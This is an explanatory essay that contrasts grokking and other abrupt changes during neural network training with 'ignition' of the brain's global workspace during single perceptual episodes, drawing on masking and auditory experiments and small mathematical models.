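# Sudden changes in AI training and ignition during a single run: two different phenomena

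## Training a model and running it

A small neural network in training can answer every sum in its training set correctly, fail most other sums for thousands more rounds, and then begin to get nearly all of those right. A person watching a screen on which a faint word flashes up among other patterns may see no word at all, but see it plainly when slightly more time separates it from the patterns. People call both threshold phenomena, but the thresholds are different. In the network, training has changed the numbers that hold what it has learned. The person's brain has hardly changed between the two displays, which may be seconds apart, but the person could report the word in only one of them.

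In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to add two numbers modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training set held 30% of the possible pairs. The networks soon answered all of these correctly, but their accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training set before rising to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. In a study of perception, *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) followed a flashed stimulus with a mask, a second image that disrupts the processing of the first. People perceive such a stimulus only if the mask comes more than about 50 milliseconds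 after it.

Models do not always learn addition abruptly. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), transformers trained on nine-digit addition improved smoothly. On three-digit addition, with one common training method, a late jump appeared under one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run) but not under another. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes one-layer networks that suddenly got better at three-digit addition but never became perfect at it. Whether a jump occurs therefore depends on the task and the run, so each run has to be checked for one.

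### Weights, activations and episodes

A neural network is a mathematical function $f(x; W)$, where $x$ is the input and $W$ is the set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed when someone uses the network. In the addition experiment, $x$ is a pair of numbers followed by an equals sign, and the output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Based on the dimensions that Nanda and colleagues give, their main network has a little over 200,000 weights, while large language models have billions.

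Training changes $W$ in small steps. At each step the training program runs the network on some examples, computes the loss (a single number that is larger the worse the answers are), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In its simplest form the rule is

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L(W_t),$$

where $t$ counts training steps, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Nanda and colleagues used a refinement of this rule that also shrinks the weights a little each time. They used the entire training set at every step, so that one pass through the data was one step, and took 40,000 steps in all.

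A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, written $W_t$ for step $t$. Checkpoints let researchers study how a model changes during training by loading the weights from, say, steps 5,000 and 15,000, giving both versions the same sum, and comparing the results. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took readings every 25 steps over runs of up to 40,000 steps, which gives a fairly fine-grained record of the change.

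Running the network is another matter. The input passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those it receives. These numbers are the activations: the network computes them from one particular input and discards or overwrites them afterwards. In a transformer the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every position in the sequence the network keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its contribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep-learning theory, gives a deliberately simplified account of the step from layer $k$ to the next, which can be written as

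$$h_{k+1,i} = h_{k,i} + A_{k,i}(h_k; W) + M_k(h_{k,i}; W).$$

Here $h_{k,i}$ is the list of numbers that enters layer $k$ at position $i$ in the text, and $h_k$ is the lists at all positions together. The attention term $A$ brings in information from other positions, and the term $M$ (a small network inside the layer, called an MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Every $h$ is an activation. The weights $W$ are part of the functions $A$ and $M$, and the equation does not change them. A forward pass is one run through the layers, from first to last.

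Nanda and colleagues ran their trained addition network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers. The weights, fixed by training, were the same for every pair, but each pair produced its own set of activations. The activation of a single unit rose and fell in a regular wave as the two numbers changed.

A language model writes text by repeating the forward pass. Each pass yields a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A reply of several hundred tokens therefore takes several hundred forward passes, during which $x$ grows and $W$ doesn't change. An episode here is the processing of one input, from presentation to response, by a system with fixed weights. It may take one forward pass or many. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the term "test-time compute" for extra computation that a trained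 model uses on a specific query, such as longer chains of written reasoning or several attempts at the same problem. All of this computation happens within episodes.

Everyday language blurs the distinction between training a model and running it, because people also say that a model "learns" a pattern from examples in its prompt. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes this in-context learning as happening at the time of use, without explicit training. In the notation above, the examples are part of $x$. They change the activations but not $W$, so their effect ends with the episode.

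In a brain, the corresponding distinction is between the strengths of the connections among neurons and the neurons' momentary firing. The parallel is rough because a brain keeps learning while it perceives. But treating the connections as fixed seems a reasonable approximation over the few hundred milliseconds in which a person does or does not notice a word.

### Phase transitions, strict and loose

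Much of the vocabulary for abrupt change comes from physics, and water is the standard example. As water heats up at ordinary pressure, its density changes only a little until the boiling point, where it drops sharply as the liquid turns to vapour. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity the experimenter varies, and density is the order parameter, the quantity the experimenter watches for an abrupt change. Liquid and vapour are the phases, and the change from one to the other is a phase transition.

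A steep curve is not enough for a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Lavie and colleagues point out that in any finite system the measured quantities normally vary smoothly with the control parameter, and a true jump exists only in the limit of a very large system. The reason is easiest to see in a formula they take from statistical physics. Suppose the probability of finding the order parameter at a value $m$ is

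$$p(m) \propto e^{-\Lambda s(m)},$$

where $s(m)$ is a kind of cost and $\Lambda$ grows with the size of the system. The system spends most of its time near the value of $m$ with the lowest cost, and strays from it by a distance of about $1/\sqrt{\Lambda}$. Make $\Lambda$ four times as large and the straying halves. In a pan of water, with its immense number of molecules, it is far too small to notice.

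Changing the control parameter changes the shape of the cost curve. If the curve has two valleys and the deeper one becomes the shallower one, a large system's preferred state jumps from one valley to the other, as in boiling. Physicists call this a first-order transition. In a second-order transition, the lowest point moves continuously away from its old position, so the order parameter grows from zero without a jump. Both transitions are less sharp in a small system, because its state strays further from the lowest point.

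Machine-learning authors often use "phase transition" much more loosely than physicists do. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) traces how the field adapted the physics terms, with training time, learning rate or model scale replacing temperature, and a measure such as accuracy replacing magnetisation. Bi and colleagues object to the common practice of fitting an S-shaped curve to one training run and declaring a transition. They want to see whether the change sharpens as the system grows, and they reject test accuracy as an order parameter because it measures the network's answers rather than its internal organisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* is less strict, and allows the term if an author names a statistic that separates the two regimes and ties it to the mechanism behind the change.

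The control parameter also presents a difficulty. Temperature is one number, but *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that "scale", though plotted on a single axis, stands for something far more complicated, which can be a mass of interdependent text, a mass of interdependent weights, or both growing together.

I don't think the loose usage matters much by itself, since most people who use the term this way know that networks don't literally change phase as water does.

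Confusion arises when an author doesn't say which quantity varied. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) explicitly defines phase transitions broadly, as any sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour, and applies this definition to three very different control parameters. The paper's method measures how much the distribution of a model's output text changes between neighbouring values of the parameter.

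The first experiment varied a number in a prompt that asked whether the number was larger than 42. The output of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, changed abruptly as the number passed 42, but the output of the untuned base models did not. The second experiment varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. As the temperature rose, the text of one small model went from frozen to sensible to random, with transitions near 0.02 and 0.5. The third experiment compared checkpoints from training. All three results are phase transitions under the broad definition, but only the third involves a change in $W$.

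A sharp change at fixed weights can also have a mundane cause. When the prompt was just a number, every Pythia model tested changed its output abruptly between 2020 and 2021. Arnold and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the software that splits text into tokens, which encodes numbers in a range below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 upwards as two.

### Four control parameters

Four control parameters matter for comparing abrupt changes in training with abrupt changes in perception.

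| Control parameter | What the experimenter compares | What stays fixed | Typical order parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Checkpoints from one training run | Architecture, training data, test inputs | Test accuracy |
| Model size | Separately trained models | Test inputs and scoring; ideally the training recipe | Benchmark accuracy |
| Stimulus strength | Episodes with weaker and stronger inputs | Weights and task | Frequency of correct report |
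| Processing time or depth | Successive moments or layers in one episode | Weights and original input | Activity of a workspace |

Training steps and model size change $W$, but stimulus strength and processing time do not. The entry for model size is somewhat idealized, because larger models are often also trained on more data.

Stimulus strength and processing time are easy to confuse because perception experiments usually involve both. Del Cul and colleagues varied the interval between stimulus and mask in small steps from trial to trial, and recorded the brain's electrical response throughout each trial. A graph of reports against the interval therefore compares separate trials, whereas a graph of brain activity against time shows how processing unfolds with the interval held fixed.

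### The global workspace and conscious access

Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, describes what happens during an episode. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed a version in terms of neurons, the global neuronal workspace theory. In both, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel, each largely shut off from the others. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning* explains that this arrangement can handle a huge amount of input at once, but that coherent action requires selecting what matters most and sharing it among the processes. In the theory, this happens through a shared workspace of limited capacity. Contents compete to enter the workspace, which broadcasts the winner to the other processes for use in speech, memory or planning. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* summarises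 the neuronal version as one in which the winning content sets off an all-or-none "ignition", an abrupt, self-amplifying entry into the workspace.

Information gains conscious access when it becomes available for report, reasoning and control. The brain may still do a good deal of processing on information that doesn't gain this access. *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* reviews experiments in which masks made a written word undetectable, but the brain still processed its identity or meaning.

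Conscious access is a functional notion that concerns what a system can do with a content. It leaves open whether having that content feels like anything, which is the question of phenomenal consciousness. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an interpretability study that looks for workspace-like representations inside trained models, draws this distinction and takes no position on felt experience. Some versions of workspace theory go further, including the one presented in *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning*, which holds that the specialised processes outside the workspace have no phenomenal consciousness at all. Someone could accept all the masking experiments and still reject that claim, because the experiments establish which stimuli people can report but don't settle whether an unreported stimulus might still be felt.

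## Ignition: a threshold crossed while one input is processed

Ignition is the abrupt entry of a content into the global workspace, and it happens within a single episode. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place it about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus. Activity then grows suddenly, amplifies itself and settles into a sustained state across the prefrontal cortex and many connected regions, including the circuits that first detected the stimulus. A stimulus below the threshold causes only a brief, limited wave of activity in specialised circuits.

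*A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data* (Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux, 2003) develops this picture in a computer simulation of neurons, to connect what people say they see with what physiologists record as they see it. The recordings include sustained activity in the primary visual area, correlated activity in distant regions, and the P300, a slow positive wave on the scalp. *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2011) reviews this simulation, later ones and related experiments. The 2003 network has four hierarchical areas. Fast connections carry signals from each area up to the next, and slower, more diffuse ones run from each area back to all the lower ones.

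### From a local wave to a global state

A simulated stimulus is a brief pulse of current at the bottom of the hierarchy. It sends a wave of excitation upwards, and the size and duration of the wave follow those of the pulse. Processing at this stage is local and graded. In a brain, the wave would activate neurons for several possible interpretations of the stimulus, some of them contradictory. These interpretations compete in the higher areas, where the neurons for one suppress those for the others through inhibitory cells.

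Meanwhile the higher areas send signals back down. If the upward wave is strong enough, these signals boost the activity that produced them, which in turn strengthens the feedback. This loop quickly sets off reverberating activity, called ignition, in all the neurons that represent the stimulus. The simulated neurons also begin to oscillate in the gamma band (above 30 cycles per second), in step across areas. Because the active workspace neurons inhibit the rest, only one content can occupy the workspace at a time. In the theory, long-range connections then broadcast the content to the rest of the cortex and keep it available there, but the simulation assumed this step rather than modeling it.

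A wave that is too weak or too brief fades out because it gathers too little feedback to sustain itself. A strong stimulus can also fail to trigger ignition if other content already occupies the workspace. Dehaene and Changeux call a stimulus subliminal if it is too weak to notice even with full attention, and preconscious if a person could have seen it but was attending to something else. In the attentional blink, for example, people miss a visible target because it follows another target within a few hundred milliseconds.

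Whether a pulse causes ignition also depends on chance. In one pair of simulated trials, the network received the same pulse twice. The wave died out in one trial and ignited the whole hierarchy in the other, because the network's spontaneous activity differed when the pulse arrived. Dehaene and Changeux therefore describe ignition as a stochastic phase transition. Its control parameter is stimulus strength, its order parameter is activity in the higher areas, and it doesn't involve learning.

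The simulation's anatomy is crude because all its upward connections use one type of receptor for the neurotransmitter glutamate (the fast AMPA receptor) and all its downward connections use another (the slower NMDA receptor), whereas real synapses mix the two. Ignition doesn't seem to depend on this simplification. *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reports similar all-or-none activity in a model of the cortex where the balance of the two receptors shifts gradually along the hierarchy. Measurements of receptors in tissue confirmed the gradient the model predicted.

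### A single unit with feedback

The core of the mechanism fits into one equation. Let a single unit stand for a population of workspace neurons that excite one another. Its activity $r$ lies between 0 and 1 and changes according to

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + \sigma(w r + s - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

with $w = 8$ and $b = 5$. Here $s$ is the input from the stimulus, $w$ is the strength of the unit's feedback on itself, and $b$ is a bias that holds the unit down when nothing drives it. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any total input into a number between 0 and 1. The term $-r$ makes activity decay, so the unit settles where decay and drive balance, at $r = \sigma(8r + s - 5)$. The weight $w$ stays fixed throughout. Learning could change it, but a single flash on a screen does not.

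With no input, the unit rests at about 0.007. An input of 1.0 raises it only to 0.02, and an input of 2.0 to about 0.10. With an input of 2.1, it settles near 0.99. Without the feedback term, inputs of 2.0 and 2.1 would give 0.047 and 0.052, so there would be no threshold between them.

To see where the jump comes from, suppose the unit has settled at some level $r$ and something nudges its activity up by a small amount $\delta$. The feedback adds $8\delta$ to the total input. The slope of $\sigma$ at a settled level is $r(1-r)$, so the drive grows by $8r(1-r)\delta$. At $r = 0.10$ this comes to $0.72\delta$, which is less than the nudge, and the activity sinks back. At $r \approx 0.146$ the feedback returns the whole of $\delta$. Between 0.146 and 0.854 it returns more than $\delta$, which means that the unit can't rest anywhere in that range. Once the input has pushed activity past the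 lower limit, it runs on upwards until $\sigma$ flattens out near 1. Rearranging the balance condition gives the input that would hold the unit at any chosen level,

$$s = \ln\frac{r}{1-r} + 5 - 8r,$$

and at $r \approx 0.146$ this is about 2.07, the threshold.

Just above the threshold, the jump starts slowly. With an input of 2.1, activity takes about 21 time constants of the decay to rise from rest to 0.2, but only about 6 more to reach 0.8.

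When the input stops, activity falls only to about 0.90 and stays there. At zero input the unit has two stable states, 0.007 and 0.90, and which one it is in depends on its history. This bistability holds for every input between about −0.07 and 2.07. A brief input has to push activity past 0.79 before it ends, or activity falls back to rest. An input of 2.1 takes about 27 units of time to do this, while an input of 5 takes fewer than two. This gives a rough idea of why a mask can hide a stimulus. If the mask cuts the input short, a stimulus that needed a little more time to ignite the workspace leaves it at rest.

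The equation always gives the same result for the same input. Random fluctuations would make the result vary near the threshold. At an input of 2.0, for instance, the stable states are 0.10 and 0.99, and a fluctuation that lifts activity from 0.10 past 0.21 would send it to 0.99.

Left alone, the unit would stay on indefinitely, unlike a person's perception of a word. Only an inhibitory input below −0.07, or a disturbance that brings its activity below 0.79, would switch it off. In the brain, ignited states are stable only for a time, and the simulations that Dehaene and Changeux review include several ways for them to end. A signal that the current content isn't serving the current goal destabilises the ignited state, and another combination of workspace neurons takes over at random. Neurons for a rival content can also outcompete the active ones and inhibit them. The workspace may not stay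 empty for long. In *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005), the simulated network ignites without any stimulus, and while such a state lasts it can block signals from the senses. This may explain why people deep in thought fail to notice obvious things in front of them.

### Digits behind a mask

If the theory is right, gradually weakening a mask should make late brain activity jump while early activity hardly changes. Del Cul and colleagues tested this by showing a digit for 16 milliseconds and then masking it with letters around its position. The letters appeared 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 milliseconds after the digit's onset. Some trials showed only the mask. After each trial, participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then moved a cursor along a scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility".

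Most of the change in visibility occurred between intervals of 33 and 66 milliseconds, with an average threshold of 43.9 milliseconds. Only 0.3% of ratings were above a quarter of the scale when there was no digit, compared with 97.4% at the longest interval. At intermediate intervals, participants mostly rated the same digit close to either zero or the maximum. At intervals of 50 and 66 milliseconds, they compared digits they reported not seeing with 5 more accurately than chance, so some information about unseen digits was still processed.

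The mask itself produces a brain response, so Del Cul and colleagues subtracted the response to the mask alone from the response to digit and mask together. The remaining response showed considerable processing of invisible digits in the visual pathway during the first 250 milliseconds. The activity that tracked visibility came after 270 milliseconds and extended over frontal, parietal and temporal regions. According to Dehaene and Changeux, part of the visual cortex (the fusiform region) became active twice. Its early response grew in proportion to the interval, and its late response showed the same jump as the reports. A late second wave in a visual area would be expected if higher areas send signals back down.

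However, the two clusters are in the ratings. The jump in the brain recordings is in an average over many trials, and we can't tell from an average whether the single trials also fell into two groups.

### Vowels in noise

Suppose that a stimulus near the threshold evokes an average response of 5 on some scale. Every trial may have produced about 5, or half of them may have produced 0 and the other half 10. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, built their experiment around this difference, and the quantity to watch is the variability across trials. If a share $p$ of trials reaches a high state with mean $\mu_H$, the rest stay in a low state with mean $\mu_L$, and both states have the same internal variance $\tau^2$, then the variance over all trials is

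$$\tau^2 + p(1-p)(\mu_H-\mu_L)^2.$$

The second term is zero when all trials are in the low state or all are in the high state, and is largest when $p = \tfrac12$. With two states, variability across trials therefore peaks near the threshold. A response that grows with the stimulus, however steeply, shows no such peak unless something else makes it vary.

Twenty participants listened for one of two French vowels, each lasting 200 milliseconds, in continuous noise. Each trial contained either noise alone or a vowel at one of five signal-to-noise ratios from −13 to −5 decibels, with 160 trials at each of the six levels. In the active session, participants named the vowel and rated how audible it was while 64 electrodes recorded from the scalp. For each participant and each moment after the vowel, Sergent and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the loudest vowel from noise alone.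 The classifier summarized each trial as one number measuring how strongly the brain was responding to a vowel.

The average response rose nonlinearly with loudness from early on. Up to about 200 milliseconds, variability across trials stayed flat or rose slightly with loudness. After that, variability was highest at around −9 to −7 decibels, where participants sometimes heard the vowel and sometimes did not. Sergent and colleagues fitted competing statistical models to the single trials. A single-state model, in which responses vary around one mean at each level, did best for the first 250 milliseconds. A two-state model did best from 250 to 700 milliseconds. For most of that period, the probability that it was the most common best model among participants was more than 95%. Afterwards the single-state model did best again.

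The two models also differ on the unheard trials. In the single-state model, the response on these trials should grow with loudness as much as it does on heard trials, whereas in the two-state model it should stay at baseline however loud the vowel was. Between 300 and 400 milliseconds, the recordings closely followed the two-state prediction. Given one heard and one unheard trial, the fitted model also ranked the heard one higher more than 75% of the time, without any information about the participants' answers.

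Reporting a sound is itself a yes-or-no decision, so the two states might come from deciding what to answer. To test this, Sergent and colleagues played the same sounds to the same people in a passive session, with unrelated tasks in between. The P300 disappeared, but activity continued until about 700 milliseconds, with a different distribution over the scalp, and variability still peaked at intermediate levels. The researchers occasionally used an on-screen question to ask participants what was on their minds, and participants answered "the sound" 19% of the time. The state of the preceding brain response predicted these answers better than chance.

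This supports the theory's account of the dynamics, but it counts against an earlier claim by its proponents that the P300 marks conscious access. Sergent and colleagues suggest that a smaller network, which they call a "global playground", shares information about a sound across the brain even without a task, and that decision processes turn it into a full workspace when there is one. It is unclear how global the playground is, because scalp recordings locate their sources poorly. They can't rule out that the apparent frontal activity in the passive session is spillover from the temporal lobes.

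### Four properties that come apart

With some noise added, the one-unit model has all the features people associate with ignition, and they all come from its strong feedback. In a real system, the same features can have separate causes.

| Property | What it means | How it can arise without ignition |
|---|---|---|
| Steep response to strength | Average activity rises sharply over a narrow range of stimulus strengths | A unit without feedback can have a steep input–output curve |
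| Two-state responses | At one fixed strength, trials fall into a high group and a low group | Attention lapses completely on some trials |
| Self-amplification | Activity feeds back and increases itself | Weak feedback boosts a signal without creating a second stable state |
| Persistence | Activity outlasts the input | A slowly fading trace keeps any level, high or low, for a while |

The evidence for the four is uneven. Steepness is easy to show, and the results with masked digits are evidence of it. The results with vowels are good evidence for two states and reasonable evidence for persistence, since the two-state period lasted until about half a second after the vowel ended.

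Self-amplification is the hardest to establish, because scalp recordings measure activity but not what drives it. The late second response of the visual cortex is consistent with feedback, and so are the effects of damage to long-range connections. Dehaene and Changeux describe patients in the first stages of multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages the brain's long-distance fibres. These patients needed a longer interval before the mask to see a target, and the increase correlated with damage in certain fibres, yet invisible stimuli influenced their responses as usual. This suggests that conscious access depends on long-range connections, but it doesn't show that signals travel around those connections and amplify themselves.

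### The case for graded access

Global neuronal workspace theory remains contested, partly over timing. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* combined scalp recordings with brain imaging and compared conditions in which participants did and did not report what they saw. Only early, brief signals were independent of reporting, while the late, lasting ones, including the P300, depended on it. The passive session with vowels points the other way, because late activity still occurred without any report, although in a changed form. The experiments used different senses and methods, so it is hard to say which generalises.

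Another rival account holds that perception becomes conscious as evidence builds up. In *Evidence accumulation relates to perceptual consciousness and monitoring*, a participant let his or her mind wander during stimuli of between half and five times the threshold intensity. Of 96 recorded neurons, 14 fired more as intensity increased. Because the firing rates are averages, the increase could reflect either graded access or a growing share of trials that jump to a high state. Accumulation and ignition may also be compatible, since Dehaene and Changeux treat conscious access as a kind of decision that the brain reaches by accumulating evidence.

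The most serious challenge to the two-state result is statistical, because a drifting threshold could produce the same pattern without anything in the listener's brain being bistable. Suppose the response on any one trial rises smoothly from 0 to 10 as the vowel gets louder, mostly over about 4 decibels. Suppose also that the listener's threshold drifts during a session of nearly three hours, between −12 decibels when attention is good and −6 when it is poor. A vowel at −9 decibels would then evoke a response of about 9.5 on the attentive trials and 0.5 on the others. The trials would fall into two groups, and variability would peak near the average threshold.

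This can mislead the test. In *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, van Rooyen (2026) ran the models of Sergent and colleagues on simulated graded data. This version was meant for language models, with thresholds that differed between items instead of drifting over time. The models wrongly indicated two states in 989 of 12,000 simulated datasets. Of these errors, 651 came from the thousand datasets with the widest spread of thresholds.

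It isn't clear whether this problem affected the test in the human experiment. Van Rooyen's re-analysis of the original recordings reproduced the main result, with the two-state model first passing 95% in the time window at 315 milliseconds. A stricter comparison let both models allow for differences between trials in the timing and size of the response. It made no mistakes on simulated graded recordings and recognised 49 of 50 simulated two-state sets. But it also found two states in 12 of 100 sets resampled from the real trials, when its criterion allowed at most one such set, so it can't yet settle the question.

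A drifting threshold can produce two groups only if the rise on each trial is steep compared with the drift. The vowel responses before 250 milliseconds showed no sign of two groups, so the steep stage would have to come later, at about the time workspace theory predicts ignition. Anyone who defends graded access this way has to accept a fairly abrupt late stage in perception, and disagrees with workspace theory mainly over whether feedback holds that stage in one of two stable states.

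## Grokking and induction heads: abrupt changes during training

Unlike ignition, grokking takes thousands of training steps and consists of changes in the weights. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers to complete tables of simple operations. Each table lists the result for every pair of elements, like a multiplication table. The network trains on some entries and has to predict the rest. It receives each element as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 12 comes after 11.

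In the most extreme run, the operation was division modulo 97 and the training set held half of the table. Accuracy on the training entries was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out entries hardly improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Loss on the held-out entries rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, so by that measure the network got worse for much of the wait.

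The rise in these figures is late more than it is fast. It seems to have taken most of the million steps, but it looks steep on a graph with a logarithmic axis, where the stretch from 100,000 to a million steps is as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. In another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the training set held 25–30% of the table, and removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, losing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training entries stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose more nearly together, leaving little delay. Networks trained on one operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, never generalised within the allotted steps, even with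 95% of the table in the training set.

The control parameter in these experiments is the number of training steps, and the usual order parameter is accuracy on held-out entries. The change persists in the weights, so a network loaded from a late checkpoint can fill in the table regardless of what it last computed.

### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and activations of their addition network and found that it turns addition into rotation. For a whole number $k$, it represents each number $a$ by the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding 113 to a number rotates it through $k$ complete turns, so numbers with the same remainder after division by 113 end up at the same position.

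In the earlier example, 100 + 20 gives 7. If $k = 14$, 100 is at 44/113 of a turn and 20 is at 54/113, not counting complete turns. These add up to 98/113, which is also the position of 7, because 7 × 14 = 98.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. If $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are the angles of the two numbers, the attention and MLP layers combine these cosines and sines according to a school identity,

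$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi,$$

and a matching one for the sine. The output layer then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$. This is 1 for the right answer and smaller for every other.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For $k = 14$, the answer 15 to the sum above would score 0.998. The main network used five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer 15 only about 1.4.

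Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies increased the loss considerably. When they kept those five and removed all the others, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a similar algorithm, based on the same trigonometric identities, in an image generator that grokked addition with pictures of numbers.

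### Slow progress under a sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they used two measures to track how much of the algorithm was present at each point in training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, which shows how well the trigonometric algorithm works alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies, which shows how well the network does from memory. Together the measures divide training into three phases.

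| Phase | Passes through the training set | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit here is a set of weights that together carry out some computation. During circuit formation, accuracy shows no visible change for 8,000 passes. The network already gets the training pairs right and still gets most of the others wrong. But the excluded loss rises, which shows that the network relies increasingly on the trigonometric algorithm for the training pairs and less on memory.

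The test answers improve well after the algorithm is in place because the memorised solution interferes with it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other operations, describes the remnants of memorisation as noise that hampers the general algorithm. In this account, grokking occurs once the general algorithm can compete with that noise.

A small calculation shows how this can hide steady progress. Suppose the algorithm adds $g$ to the score of the right answer, while memorisation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to all 113 scores. The network's answer is the one with the highest score. With $g = 1$ the network is right about 8% of the time, with $g = 3$ about 66%, and with $g = 5$ about 99%. Accuracy depends only on the ratio of signal to noise, so reducing the noise through cleanup works as well as strengthening the signal.

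How the answers are scored doesn't explain the whole jump. The test loss, which registers even small changes in probability, also falls suddenly, and so does the sum of the squared weights. Nanda and colleagues describe grokking as a process in which training gradually amplifies a mechanism and then removes the memorised one. That seems right, but the removal is fairly quick compared with what comes before it.

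The measures also depend on hindsight. Computing the restricted loss halfway through the run requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a jump will come.

### Why the network gives up what it memorised

After memorisation the training loss is close to zero, so the gradient gives the network little reason to change. The pressure comes from weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at every step:

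$$W_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,W_t - \eta\,g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the change that the training program derives from the gradient, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Nanda and colleagues used $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, so decay shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step. If a weight contributes nothing to the training answers, the gradient doesn't counteract the decay, and the weight halves in about 700 steps.

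Both the memorised solution and the trigonometric one fit the training pairs, but the trigonometric one does so with smaller weights, so training that constantly shrinks the weights favours it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the process as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits, and hypothesises that only these two families of circuits matter for the loss in modular addition.

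The competition plausibly explains why the amount of data matters. A memorised table has to hold more with every example, while the trigonometric algorithm is the same however many sums it handles. Memorising a small training set therefore takes relatively few resources, and replacing the table with the algorithm saves less. With enough data, Nanda and colleagues found that the training and test losses both dropped sharply after some time, with no gap between them. A network can therefore learn abruptly without grokking, which also requires the test loss to fall later than the training loss.

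Weight decay seems to be a strong influence on grokking, though other pressures can produce it too, but more slowly. Nanda and colleagues report that their networks did not grok modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting). The million-step run by Power and colleagues, however, used no weight decay. That run was 25 times as long as Nanda and colleagues' main one, and Power and colleagues suggest that random noise in training can also push a network towards solutions that generalise. When they compared methods directly, weight decay more than halved the data needed relative to most alternatives.

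*Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the set-up was slightly non-standard and the effect was weaker than on arithmetic.

### Grokking in the pretraining of language models

A language model first learns to predict text in a long stage called pretraining, during which it usually sees each text about once. Pretraining has no small training set for the model to fit perfectly and no obvious test set, so researchers have had to adapt the definition of grokking.

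Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters that sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss had become low and stayed low. They gave each checkpoint some extra training in following instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

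Test performance began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised a good deal of text, and the lag was longer for mathematics and code. This happened at different times for different kinds of text, so the model had no single moment of grokking. Li and colleagues call this pattern local grokking. They also found that after the loss on the texts had levelled off, the routes that different texts took through the experts became more alike. This fits the idea that the model was replacing separate solutions with shared ones.

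The sharp jumps in their graphs are weaker evidence than they appear. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly. Each group's accuracy has to jump at its checkpoint, because the model got every question in the group wrong at the checkpoint before. "Memorised" is also a loose term here, since, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the loss on a text can settle before the model has trained on it.

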